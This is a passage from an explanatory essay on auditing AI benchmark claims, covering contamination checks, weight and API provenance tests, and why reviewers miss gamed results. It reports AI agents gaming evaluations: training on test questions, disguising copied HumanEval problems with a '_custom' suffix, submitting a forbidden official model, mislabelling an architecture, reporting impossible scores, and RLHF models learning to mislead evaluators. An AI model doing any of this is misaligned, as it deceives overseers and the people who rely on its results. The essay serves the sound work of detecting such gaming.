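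Suppose a judge gives an agent's report 8 out of 10, then gives it 5 after the auditor replaces the headings and confident phrases with plain prose. The same editing lowers an honest reference report from 7 to 6.5. By the earlier calculation, about 2.5 of the 3 lost marks came from the presentation. The auditor needs someone to confirm that the edited report still contains the same information, because an edit that removed information would lower an honest report's mark too.

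It is also worth checking that the judge's score changes when the content does. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a software library for testing LLM judges, makes some edits that preserve the meaning, which should leave the score unchanged, and others that alter it, which should change the score. *RubricRobustness* takes answers that a judge has already scored and damages them by reversing statements, deleting parts or adding irrelevant text. If the scores barely fall, an agent could earn credit for wrong answers, and edits to style would not reveal this problem.

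When a model may have memorised the questions, the auditor has to replace the test. An early example is GSM1k, which researchers at Scale AI built in 2024 to check scores on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. They wrote new problems and matched them to the old ones in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. Without this matching, a lower score could simply have meant that the new problems were harder. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models scored about the same on both sets. The leading models' stable scores also worked like an honest reference submission, since a harder test should have lowered them too.

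New questions remove the benefit of memorised answers, but they don't fix a grader that is too lenient. They also stop being new once someone publishes them or a developer trains on them.

### Exploits that nobody suspected

An ablation can remove only the exploits the auditor has thought of, so the surviving share is best read as an upper limit on the honest share, after correcting for honest losses and chance. In the arithmetic example, the limit fell from 45 to 22.5 percent when the auditor discovered the second exploit, and discovering a third could lower it further.

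Even Dan and colleagues' strict conditions leave open one known route to the public fixes. These are older than the models, so a model may have seen them in training. A score of 99.4 percent with the network closed could therefore include some remembered solutions.

The best protection is to search the records again after each rerun, as Poolside did after repairing its environments. A rerun puts the agent in a situation that the auditor has never observed, and a new exploit is most likely to appear where the auditor has just closed one. An audit of the runs after the repair uncovered the 24 sessions in *Avalon-M1*. Anyone who had looked only at the score would have counted the solutions from GitHub as part of the gain that survived the repair.

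## Checking that the submission is still the claimed kind of artifact

Recomputing a score and removing exploits can show that a model legitimately scores 58 percent on an arithmetic test, but not that it is the model the submitter described.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download, and advertised its second place on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes were genuine, but they were for an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena also changed its policies and added the downloadable model to the ranking, where it placed 32nd, according to TechCrunch. Recomputing the experimental model's score would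 have confirmed the score without revealing that developers who downloaded Maverick were getting a different model.

### Turning a category into conditions

The phrase "a model trained from this base" is too vague to settle borderline cases. The auditor should replace it with conditions that a submission can clearly fail, and should do so before any results arrive, because after that everyone knows who would win and lose under each possible ruling.

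For the company with the small arithmetic model, the conditions might be:

- The agent starts from the exact file that the company supplied.
- Every change to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) comes from training that the agent ran within its ten hours.
- The agent does not copy or average in weights from any other model.
- The training data contains no test questions or answers, including reworded ones.
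- The model runs in the company's standard software, without a helper program that does the sums.

The company still has to decide whether the agent may train its model on solutions written by a stronger model. This practice, called distillation, is a common way to transfer ability between models without copying weights. If the rules do not mention it, the agent and the auditor can reasonably make opposite assumptions.

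### How PostTrainBench enforces its conditions

PostTrainBench had to settle such questions for agents with almost complete freedom. Rank and colleagues pair each of four base models (roughly 1.7 to 4 billion parameters) with each of seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, function calling, creative writing and health advice. For each of the 28 pairs, an agent gets ten hours on one H100 GPU to train the model, with open internet access and a script that measures the model's score. The agent must find its own data and write its own training code.

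The ICML 2026 version of Rank and colleagues' paper gives the best agent's score as 27.9 percent, up from 23.2 percent in the March version. The official instruction-tuned models, which the developers made from the same base models, average 51.1 percent. An agent could therefore nearly double the best score by downloading the four official models. Replacing all 28 untrained models with official ones would raise the average from 7.5 to 51.1 percent, or about 1.6 points for each model replaced. Even one undetected substitution could easily matter to a weak agent. Kimi K2.5, for example, scored 10.3 percent in the March version, only 2.8 points above the untrained models.

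The rules ban training on test data, changing the evaluation software and using a different model, and they require agents to work inside their own directory. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, suggests that these four rules may be patches added after preliminary experiments. Rank and colleagues' account partly supports this, since they updated the prompt and introduced an LLM judge after one agent altered the evaluation software and another downloaded an official model.

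The judge is also an agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex. It reads the code from each run and gives one verdict on the training data and another on the models used. Under its instructions, agents may download other models to inspect or run, and may continue training earlier versions of their own models, but they may not fine-tune or submit a model that they did not derive from the assigned base themselves. If it is unclear whether training and test data overlap, the judge must treat the data as disallowed.

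A flagged run receives the score of the untrained base model. This prevents a contaminated result from raising the average, but the agents' instructions do not mention the penalty, so it cannot deter them.

### What the judge found

The March version reports 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest scorer, received 12 of them in 84 runs, a rate of 14 percent. Eight of the 12 were for HumanEval, a programming benchmark on which Opus 4.6 had only 12 runs. If each flag belongs to a different run, the judge flagged two thirds of the agent's HumanEval runs. It flagged none of the agent's runs with SmolLM3, so the eight flags fall among the other nine HumanEval runs.

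Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Opus 4.6 fits that explanation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score in the March version and no flags.

Some of the methods were obvious, and others were hard to classify. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, which would defeat a simple filter. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had honestly tried in another run to exclude test problems by searching for each function's name followed by an opening bracket, and the suffix would have prevented a match.

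Agents also contaminated their data indirectly. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did so through BFCL's mislabelled "train" subset, and Opus 4.6 through a public programming dataset that included problems derived from HumanEval. In both cases, an auditor who checked only the dataset's name would have missed the overlap.

Other runs are harder to judge. Opus 4.6 studied the BFCL questions its model got wrong and generated training examples to address those failures. Kimi K2.5 read the HealthBench evaluation files and wrote training data to match their themes and marking criteria. Rank and colleagues count both as contamination, although the judge's instructions allow agents to view test questions. A clearer rule would state whether agents may use what they learn from the questions to design training data.

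The one model substitution reported in this audit was easy to recognise from the code. After its attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced garbage, Kimi K2.5 submitted Qwen3-1.7B, the official instruction-tuned model, and disclosed the substitution in a note in its script. A program that checked only the score would have counted the model as one Kimi K2.5 had trained.

In another run, Gemini 3 Pro trained the assigned base model, SmolLM3, but falsely declared its architecture as Qwen2. It had trained the model with one chat format and then discovered that the evaluation script would use another. The script chose the format from the declared architecture, so changing the declaration changed how the script tested the model. The agent left the evaluation script and templates untouched, as the rules required, and disclosed the change in its final message. A rule that the declared architecture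 must match the assigned model would have made the change a clear violation. Running the model again with the correct label would show how much the change affected the score.

A score above the official model's can also need this check. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on BFCL, compared with 67 percent for Google's own instruction-tuned version. Submitting Google's model would not have produced that score, but training on the test could have. The same agent has been found training on BFCL's evaluation questions, so confidence in the 89 percent depends on whether the judge caught every contaminated run.

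Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can produce both false positives and false negatives. The judge is also limited because it reads code rather than comparing weights. If an agent downloads a model with a single typed command, the saved training scripts may contain no trace of the download.

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) describes a later automated training system that builds some of the conditions into its workflow. Training can start only from the assigned base model, and the system records a digest, a short fingerprint of the contents, for every data source. An auditor can then establish exactly which data a run used. The digests do not show whether the data contains test questions, so someone still has to search it.

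### Counting the parameters of an adding machine

When an artifact's category depends on a count, the counting rule is part of the definition. In AdderBoard, a public contest maintained by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, entrants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models, and the contest measures its size by its number of parameters, meaning weights and other adjustable values.

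The AdderBoard contest grew out of an experiment in which Papailiopoulos gave two coding agents the same request. Claude Code returned a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. By April 2026 the smallest trained entry had 62 parameters, and the smallest with weights set by hand had 10. AdderBoard ranks the two kinds separately because a hand-built model shows that a transformer of that size can represent addition, while a trained one shows that a general learning method can find the solution. The weights alone may not show how they were produced, so the auditor also needs the training code.

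An agent in Ganesan's research system appeared to reduce the model's parameter count to one. It had turned four of the model's weights into constants in the Python program, where they were not counted as parameters. Under strict counting, the model still had five.

A much simpler program illustrates the trick. A program that stores the number 10 as a weight and multiplies its input by that weight has one parameter, but it has none if the programmer writes "10 × input" directly into the code. Both versions give the same answers, so testing their accuracy cannot distinguish them. AdderBoard's verification script tries 10 difficult sums and 10,000 random ones, then reports the accuracy, the running time and whether the entry passed. Ganesan's five-parameter model got all 10,010 right, but that result does not establish the parameter count.

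AdderBoard's rules therefore also cover the program around the model. The model must generate the digits one at a time, and the program may not pair up digits or handle carries itself. Papailiopoulos's practical test is that the same inference code should work for a different task when given different weights. If four of the five weights are constants in the program, changing the weight file changes only one number, and most of the addition logic stays in the program.

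The rules have to be somewhat strict, because a line of Python can add two numbers with no parameters, and if that were allowed, the smallest "transformer" would be an ordinary calculator. Strict rules also make entries comparable and keep entrants from having to copy a rival's trick for counting parameters.

No rule for counting parameters captures everything people mean by a small model. AdderBoard's count excludes fixed positional encodings, which mark each digit's position. One 36-parameter entry uses a fixed value of log(10) to weight positions by powers of ten. This value contains useful knowledge about decimal addition but adds nothing to the count. Counting such constants would remove this advantage, but it would depart from the usual convention for counting a transformer's parameters.

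Parameters can also hold different amounts of information. A designer could pack several short weights into one 64-bit number and have the program unpack them. OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest limited the combined size of the code and the compressed model, which removes much of the benefit of moving information between them. However, this limit applies to the size of the whole program rather than the number of parameters in the network.

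Rules can also be too strict and exclude good engineering. AdderBoard counts a weight once even if the model uses it in several places, and many of its smallest entries depend on this. A rule that counted every use would discourage a legitimate way to make models smaller. Where people disagree about a rule, the organiser can publish the count under each interpretation. Ganesan does this for the previous AdderBoard record, which he lists as "6 (disputed), 10 strict".

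### Comparing files and weights

When the claim concerns a model's origin, the easiest check is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. Two files with the same SHA-256 hash are, for practical purposes, identical. The auditor needs the submitted file and either a trusted copy of the original or a trusted hash of it. Comparing hashes would identify an unchanged copy of Qwen3-1.7B more reliably than checking its name, which differs from that of the assigned model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only by the missing suffix.

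Hashes can also connect a score to a release. If a developer publishes the hash of the weights that an evaluator tested, anyone who downloads the model can check that it is the same one.

A hash mismatch proves very little, because the hash changes completely if a single weight changes or the same weights are saved in a different number format. Legitimate training also changes the hash, so to check a fine-tuned model, the auditor has to compare the weights themselves.

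It is not enough to show that the submission resembles the assigned base, since the forbidden official model usually descends from that base as well. Let B be the base model's weights, I the official instruction-tuned model's and S the submission's, each written as one long list of numbers. The auditor measures the distance from S to each of the other two and compares the direction in which each model moved away from the base:

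cosine = (S − B) · (I − B) / (‖S − B‖ × ‖I − B‖)

A cosine near 1 means that the submission moved in almost the same direction as the official model, while a value near 0 means that the two directions have little in common. In an invented example, the official model is 10 units from the base and the agent's own training moves a model by 1 unit in an unrelated direction:

| How the agent made the submission | Distance from base | Distance from official model | Cosine |
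|---|---|---|---|
| Trained the base | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Trained the official model | 10.0 | 1.0 | 0.995 |
| Averaged the base and the official model | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1 |

Two legitimate training runs may move the base model in somewhat similar directions because both teach it to follow instructions. The auditor should therefore train several reference models from the base, using ordinary methods and the same time limit, and measure the distances and cosines they produce.

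The training method can also leave evidence in the weights. Many PostTrainBench agents used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small adjustment to each selected weight matrix. The adjustment has a low rank, meaning that it combines only a few patterns of change. If the training log records LoRA adjustments of rank 16, but the difference between the submission and the base model has a much higher rank, the log is incomplete. Rounding adds small differences, so the auditor should look for a sharp drop in the size of the patterns after the sixteenth. Repeated LoRA runs can also add up to a higher rank, and full fine-tuning does not limit the rank.

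A submitter can disguise copied weights by shuffling a neural network's internal units. In many layers, this does not alter any answer if the submitter makes matching changes to the next layer, but the distance between the copied weights and the originals becomes large.

Shuffling a model to disguise its origin is a serious problem for an auditor who has to prove that it came from a forbidden model. The disguise helps much less when the submitter has to show that the model came from a permitted base, because a shuffled model no longer resembles that base either. The rules should therefore require submitters to demonstrate the link to the permitted base.

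None of these comparisons can detect training on test questions. A contaminated model may have exactly the right ancestry.

### Statistical tests of shared ancestry

Auditors sometimes need to know whether two models are related when the submitter has not documented their history. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests for this using the order of the models' internal units, which is arbitrary. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order, while two models that began from separate random weights would have the same order only by chance.

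The test measures the similarity of two models, shuffles the units of one model many times, and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the original order is no more special than any of the shuffled ones. The probability of a match at least this good by chance is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If none of 999 shuffles matches as well as the original order, the p-value is 1/1,000. This version of the test requires the weights of both models, which must have the same design, and it assumes that training treats the units interchangeably. A submitter can defeat it by shuffling the copied model's units before submitting.

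Zhu and colleagues therefore also propose a version that first matches units by how they respond to inputs. This version withstands shuffling and can compare models of different designs, but it no longer gives exact probabilities. They tested 210 pairs made from 21 public models and correctly identified every related pair.

In a contest like PostTrainBench, a test for shared ancestry should identify both a model trained from the assigned base and a model trained from the official version as relatives of the base. The auditor still needs the distances and directions in the table to tell the two apart.

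An auditor who can query a model but not inspect its weights can test whether it descends from another model by comparing their answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena measure how often a suspected descendant and its supposed parent produce the same next word, or piece of a word, and compare that rate with the rate for unrelated models. On two collections totaling more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the real relationships, and 90 to 95 percent of the relationships it reported were real.

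Such a test needs a good set of unrelated models for comparison. Heavy retraining can hide which model a submission was derived from, and distillation may produce a false match, because a model trained on another's answers can resemble it without containing any of its weights. An output test alone is therefore poor evidence against an agent that was allowed to use distillation.

### When only an API is available

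An API lets users send questions to a model that runs on someone else's computers. The operator can change the model without telling users, so a score measured through an API may not apply to the weights the developer publishes.

This problem became public with Reflection 70B. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced it as the world's best open model and described it as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found that the published weights did no better on a general-knowledge test than the older Llama 3 70B. Users who compared the weights also found them closer to Llama 3 than to Llama 3.1. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave testers access to a private API. The API's results were better, though still below the original claims, and Artificial Analysis warned that it could not verify which model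 it had tested.

Some users concluded from the API's replies that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, denied this. He later published a post-mortem that reported lower scores on two mathematics tests than the announcement had, and attributed the difference to a bug in the original evaluation code. What a model writes about its own identity is weak evidence, because models often learn from text that other models produced.

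An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights can do better by comparing many answers from the API with answers from that copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the API's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

For a question with two possible answers, identical answers can be given a similarity of 1 and different ones 0. If the reference model chooses A 60 percent of the time and the API 30 percent, two reference answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two API answers with probability 0.58, and one of each with probability 0.46. Adding the first two probabilities and subtracting twice the third gives 0.52 + 0.58 − 0.92 = 0.18. The result would be zero if both sources chose A equally often. Chance also produces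 small differences in a limited sample, so the auditor repeatedly mixes the two sets of answers, splits them at random and checks how often the result is at least as large.

Gao and colleagues applied their test to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the published weights. The test does not identify the cause. A provider may have substituted another model, but storing the weights with less precision to save memory, or making a mistake in the sampling software, can also change the answers. A buyer may want to know about those changes too.

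A provider can make detection much harder by substituting the model only occasionally. Suppose the provider in the example uses the other model for one request in ten. The API then returns A 57 percent of the time, which is 3 points below the reference rate, compared with 30 points below under full substitution. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, an auditor who knows the reference rate exactly and counts the answers to this one question needs about 20 requests for an 80 percent chance of detecting full substitution, and about 2,100 for the same chance of detecting the occasional substitution.

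Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined this tactic and other ways to evade an audit. They found that subtle substitutions, such as a lower-precision copy of the same model, were hard to detect from text alone. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word are more informative, but many APIs do not provide them. A provider might also recognise an audit from its unusual questions and send only those to the genuine model, so audit questions should resemble ordinary traffic.

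An outsider usually has no trusted copy of a closed model to compare with. An auditor can save the model's answers on the day of the evaluation and test later whether the API still behaves the same way. This can reveal later changes, but not whether the evaluated model was the one the provider claimed.

Cai and colleagues discuss trusted execution environments as a stronger alternative. These are protected areas of a computer whose hardware can sign a statement about the software running inside. If that software checks the hash of the model file, the provider can prove which file it is using without publishing the weights. The provider has to install such a system, and the auditor has to trust the hardware maker and inspect the software that makes the check. The signed statement identifies only the file, so the auditor still needs the training records to check a claim about how the model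 was trained.

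## Why reviewers without domain expertise miss failures

Comparing weights, rerunning agents and removing exploits take time and specialist knowledge, and many people who act on a benchmark score have neither. Buyers, managers and journalists are usually casual reviewers, meaning that they judge a result from its report or headline number and either lack domain expertise or don't run anything themselves.

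Reviewers without domain expertise miss some gaming because they do not know how good a result can plausibly be, or because they mistake an exploit for an accepted technique. They miss other cases because they never receive the evidence, and an expert with the same documents would miss those too. Fluent writing and a high score can also make any reader less suspicious, including an expert in a hurry.

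### Evidence the reviewer never sees

Suppose the agent with the arithmetic model trains 20 versions, scores each on the 200 test questions and submits the best. Its report describes one training run and gives one score. Every statement in the report is true, and a professor of machine learning could not detect the selection by reading it. The selection is visible only in the agent's log, which contains all 20 scores.

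In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much such records help. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a research project and write a paper about it. For each of four flaws, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the flaw. Some flaws arose in the systems' own work, and the researchers planted those that were rare or absent. To plant a data leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test set, and altered the logs to match.

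An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then had to decide whether each project had the flaw. It worked either from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code together:

| Flaw | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
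| Selection after seeing test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Half of the projects had the flaw, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The judge did hardly better when working from the papers. With logs and code, it caught 78 percent of the flawed projects but also wrongly flagged 30 percent of the sound ones.

The largest improvement was for test data used in training, which is visible in the code that splits the data but rarely in a paper's prose. Part of that improvement may be because the leaks were planted. A leak that a researcher inserts in one place and also records in the log may be easier to find than a natural one. The judge also had detailed instructions for each flaw. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a person would gain from the same files, and someone who can't read code would presumably gain less.

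### Results too good to be possible

In another experiment, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah capped the score an honest method could reach. The systems had to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes. The researchers reversed 20 or 30 percent of the labels in the test set at random. Even a model that has learned the exact rule gets every reversed label wrong, so it scores only 80 or 70 percent.

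In 20 such runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent three times and 97.5 percent once. It had used only part of the data or invented new datasets, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. The researchers found no sign that it had trained on the test data. A reviewer who knew the limit could have seen from the reported score alone that something was wrong, but other reviewers would have thought 100 percent was an excellent result.

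Few real tasks have such an exact limit, but an expert can often calculate an approximate one. Suppose a graphics processor can move at most 2,000 gigabytes per second to and from its memory, and a program has to read one gigabyte and write another. The program needs at least

2 gigabytes / 2,000 gigabytes per second = 0.001 seconds, or 1 millisecond

A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds is therefore impossible, however convincing the code looks. A reviewer who does this calculation would catch a program like the kernel described earlier, which appeared very fast because it did no work. A reviewer who knows only that the old program took 10 milliseconds sees a hundredfold speed-up and has no reason to suspect that the maximum possible is tenfold.

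Knowing the limit helps only when a score is greatly exaggerated. In one run, Agent Laboratory scored 71 percent where the limit was 70, because it had tested on only part of the data. An excess that small could easily have been luck. In another run, it invented a dataset and scored 66 percent, which was below the limit and looked ordinary. The researchers found both problems in the code and logs.

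### Exploits that look like accepted techniques

Machine learning developers routinely train several models and keep the best. They are supposed to choose it using a validation set, a group of examples reserved for such decisions. If they use the test set instead, luck inflates the winner's score, as it did for the best of the 20 equal teams. The two versions of the code may differ only in one file name, so a reviewer who knows only that selecting the best model is standard practice will accept both.

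Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested whether the two research systems make this mistake. They took five candidate experiments from a project and ranked them from best to worst, with the training, validation and test scores all in the same order. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignores test scores should choose as before. The table gives the share of 200 trials in which each system chose each candidate:

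| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate in the original condition, but chose it almost half the time when that candidate had the highest test score. Both systems were designed to have access to test scores during selection, so this could happen without any attempt to cheat. The resulting paper would describe trying several approaches and reporting the most successful, as a careful researcher's paper might.

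Other exploits also look innocent. In PostTrainBench, an agent added the suffix "_custom" to copied test problems, which a reviewer could mistake for a naming convention. To judge such a case, a reviewer has to know the conditions that make a technique legitimate and check whether the submitter met them. General expertise may not be enough, since an excellent statistician who has never trained a language model might not think to ask where a function's name came from.

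### Fluent writing and impressive numbers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested how well invented research could pass review. GPT-5 wrote machine-learning papers about experiments that nobody had run, and three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed them. The researchers averaged the reviewers' overall scores.

The researchers used 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference, to set two thresholds for acceptance. They set the stricter one so that the models would accept about 32 percent of real submissions, as the conference did. Papers above the looser threshold had an estimated chance of at least 50 percent of being accepted by the conference's human reviewers.

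| How the invented paper misleads | Accepted, strict threshold | Accepted, loose threshold | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims very large gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Chooses weak methods for comparison | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Displays elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polishes the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hides a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
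| Combines all five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The study's headline figure of 82 percent applies only to the most successful strategy at the looser threshold. But even at the stricter threshold, invented papers with very large gains passed about twice as often as real submissions. Such gains should make reviewers more careful, but these reviewers seem to have treated them mainly as a strength. The size of the effect is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues did not include invented papers that used none of the strategies.

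Reviewers sometimes gave accepting scores to papers they had flagged for integrity concerns. Among papers that claimed very large gains, o3 flagged 38 percent but still gave a third of the flagged papers an accepting score. o4-mini flagged fewer than 5 percent and gave all of the flagged papers an accepting score.

People can also approve wrong answers because the answers look convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people approve of. Their models were small and are now old. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program.

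The evaluators had relevant experience but little time. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a passage. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

For the passages, the training reward came from a model that predicted human judgments, either of similar arguments or of general chatbot answers. For the programs, the researchers rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how often the evaluators approved wrong answers:

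| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, judgments of chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after RLHF. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort. But the programs written after RLHF were harder to read and better at passing simple tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the official tests. The program from before RLHF passed 58.3 percent of the official tests, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

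One of the questions about passages was about what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. The model wrongly answered that publishers would have more money, and supported this with an invented quotation full of statistics. An evaluator agreed, citing the statistics. Even if the figures had been genuine, they would not have shown that publishers benefit, because they described gains to national economies.

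The time limit probably contributed to these errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,700 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Nobody could check an argument against the whole passage in the three minutes allowed. The percentages therefore apply to hurried reviewers, who might have done much better with an hour.

### What the original authors noticed

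Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who knew the subject exceptionally well. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days to work, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They scored one paper 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

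The first paper was about whether developers can control the "personas" that language models adopt. David Africa of AISI thought the agent had picked the personality traits by hand without a good reason, used too little training data, and chosen a measure that might be circular. The results looked to him like the product of choices made after the fact.

The second paper was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "a huge leap", because a few failures cannot show that every other signal would fail. Nguyen also recognised that much of the work repeated earlier papers. Both reviewers complained that the writing obscured what the agent had done.

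An AI reviewing service had recommended accepting early drafts of these papers. Another AI reviewer, which the agents consulted repeatedly, rejected every draft and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. In these two cases, the experts were better at recognising which objections mattered most.

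Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking in the agents' work, so the reviews show that experts can recognise weak research but not whether they can detect gaming. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question.

To measure how much domain expertise helps, a researcher would have to give experts and non-experts the same gamed results, files and amount of time. None of the experiments above did this. Wen and colleagues used only experienced evaluators and did not vary their ability, while Jiang and colleagues used only language models. It is reasonable to infer that experts catch more implausible results and misused techniques, but these studies did not measure how many more.

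### How much experts miss

Peer review at scientific journals provides better evidence of how much qualified people overlook. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in it. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

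Reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how a study assigns participants to treatments, more often than any other error. More than 60 percent of those who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of those who did not, so favourable reviews often came from people who had missed a serious flaw. The reviewers may not have specialised in the test papers' exact subject, and the errors were faults of method, not attempts at gaming. Still, given this result, it is hard to assume that a qualified reader will find most of a paper's errors.

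Experts also tend to notice different problems from one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. When two people reviewed the same paper, the second raised only about 26 percent of the first's criticisms.

The researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't measure a detection rate directly, but the overlap between reviewers allows a rough estimate. If two reviewers work independently and every problem is equally easy to find, the share of one reviewer's findings that the other also made estimates the other's detection rate. This gives about 26 percent, close to the 29 percent (2.58 out of 9) for the first BMJ paper. The two figures may be close by coincidence, because the criticisms included minor points and journals often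 choose reviewers for their different specialities. But both are low enough to suggest that a single expert reviewer misses many problems.

An AI reviewer can find some of these. About 26 percent of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and the scientists judged 82 percent of those to be correct. Sixty percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent for each paper's best human reviewer. That comparison probably favors GPT-5.2, which could make at most five criticisms per paper and so could leave out its weaker ones. GPT-5.2 was also wrong more often than the best human reviewer.

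Adding AI reviewers brings less variety than adding human reviewers. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers, about 21 percent of the AI pairs made the same point, compared with about 3 percent of the human pairs. Like casual reviewers, the AI reviewers also had limited knowledge of the methods used in particular subfields.

A reviewer's qualifications are a poor guide to how well they will review. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. According to *Peer Review*, which summarises the study, no identifiable type of training or experience predicted performance. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*, though, cites evidence that reviewers with a background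 in statistics or epidemiology get higher ratings. Both findings depend on editors' ratings, and an editor may not know which errors a reviewer missed.

### What a clean sample can establish

Even a reviewer who recognises every kind of gaming may read a sample that contains none. Suppose agents gamed 3 percent of a large number of runs, and this reviewer reads 50 runs chosen at random. Each run has a 97 percent chance of being free of gaming, so the chance that all 50 are is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 percent.

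A reviewer who recognises only 40 percent of gamed runs has a 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012 chance of finding gaming in any one run. This reviewer finds nothing in 50 runs with probability 0.988⁵⁰, or 55 percent. In general, if p is the share of gamed runs, d the share of them that the reviewer recognises, and n the number of runs in the sample, then

chance of finding nothing = (1 − p × d)ⁿ

The table also includes a reviewer with a detection rate of 29 percent, the share of major errors that BMJ reviewers found in their first paper:

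| Share of gamed runs the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding nothing in 50 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 99 |
| 40% | 55% | 249 |
| 29% | 65% | 343 |

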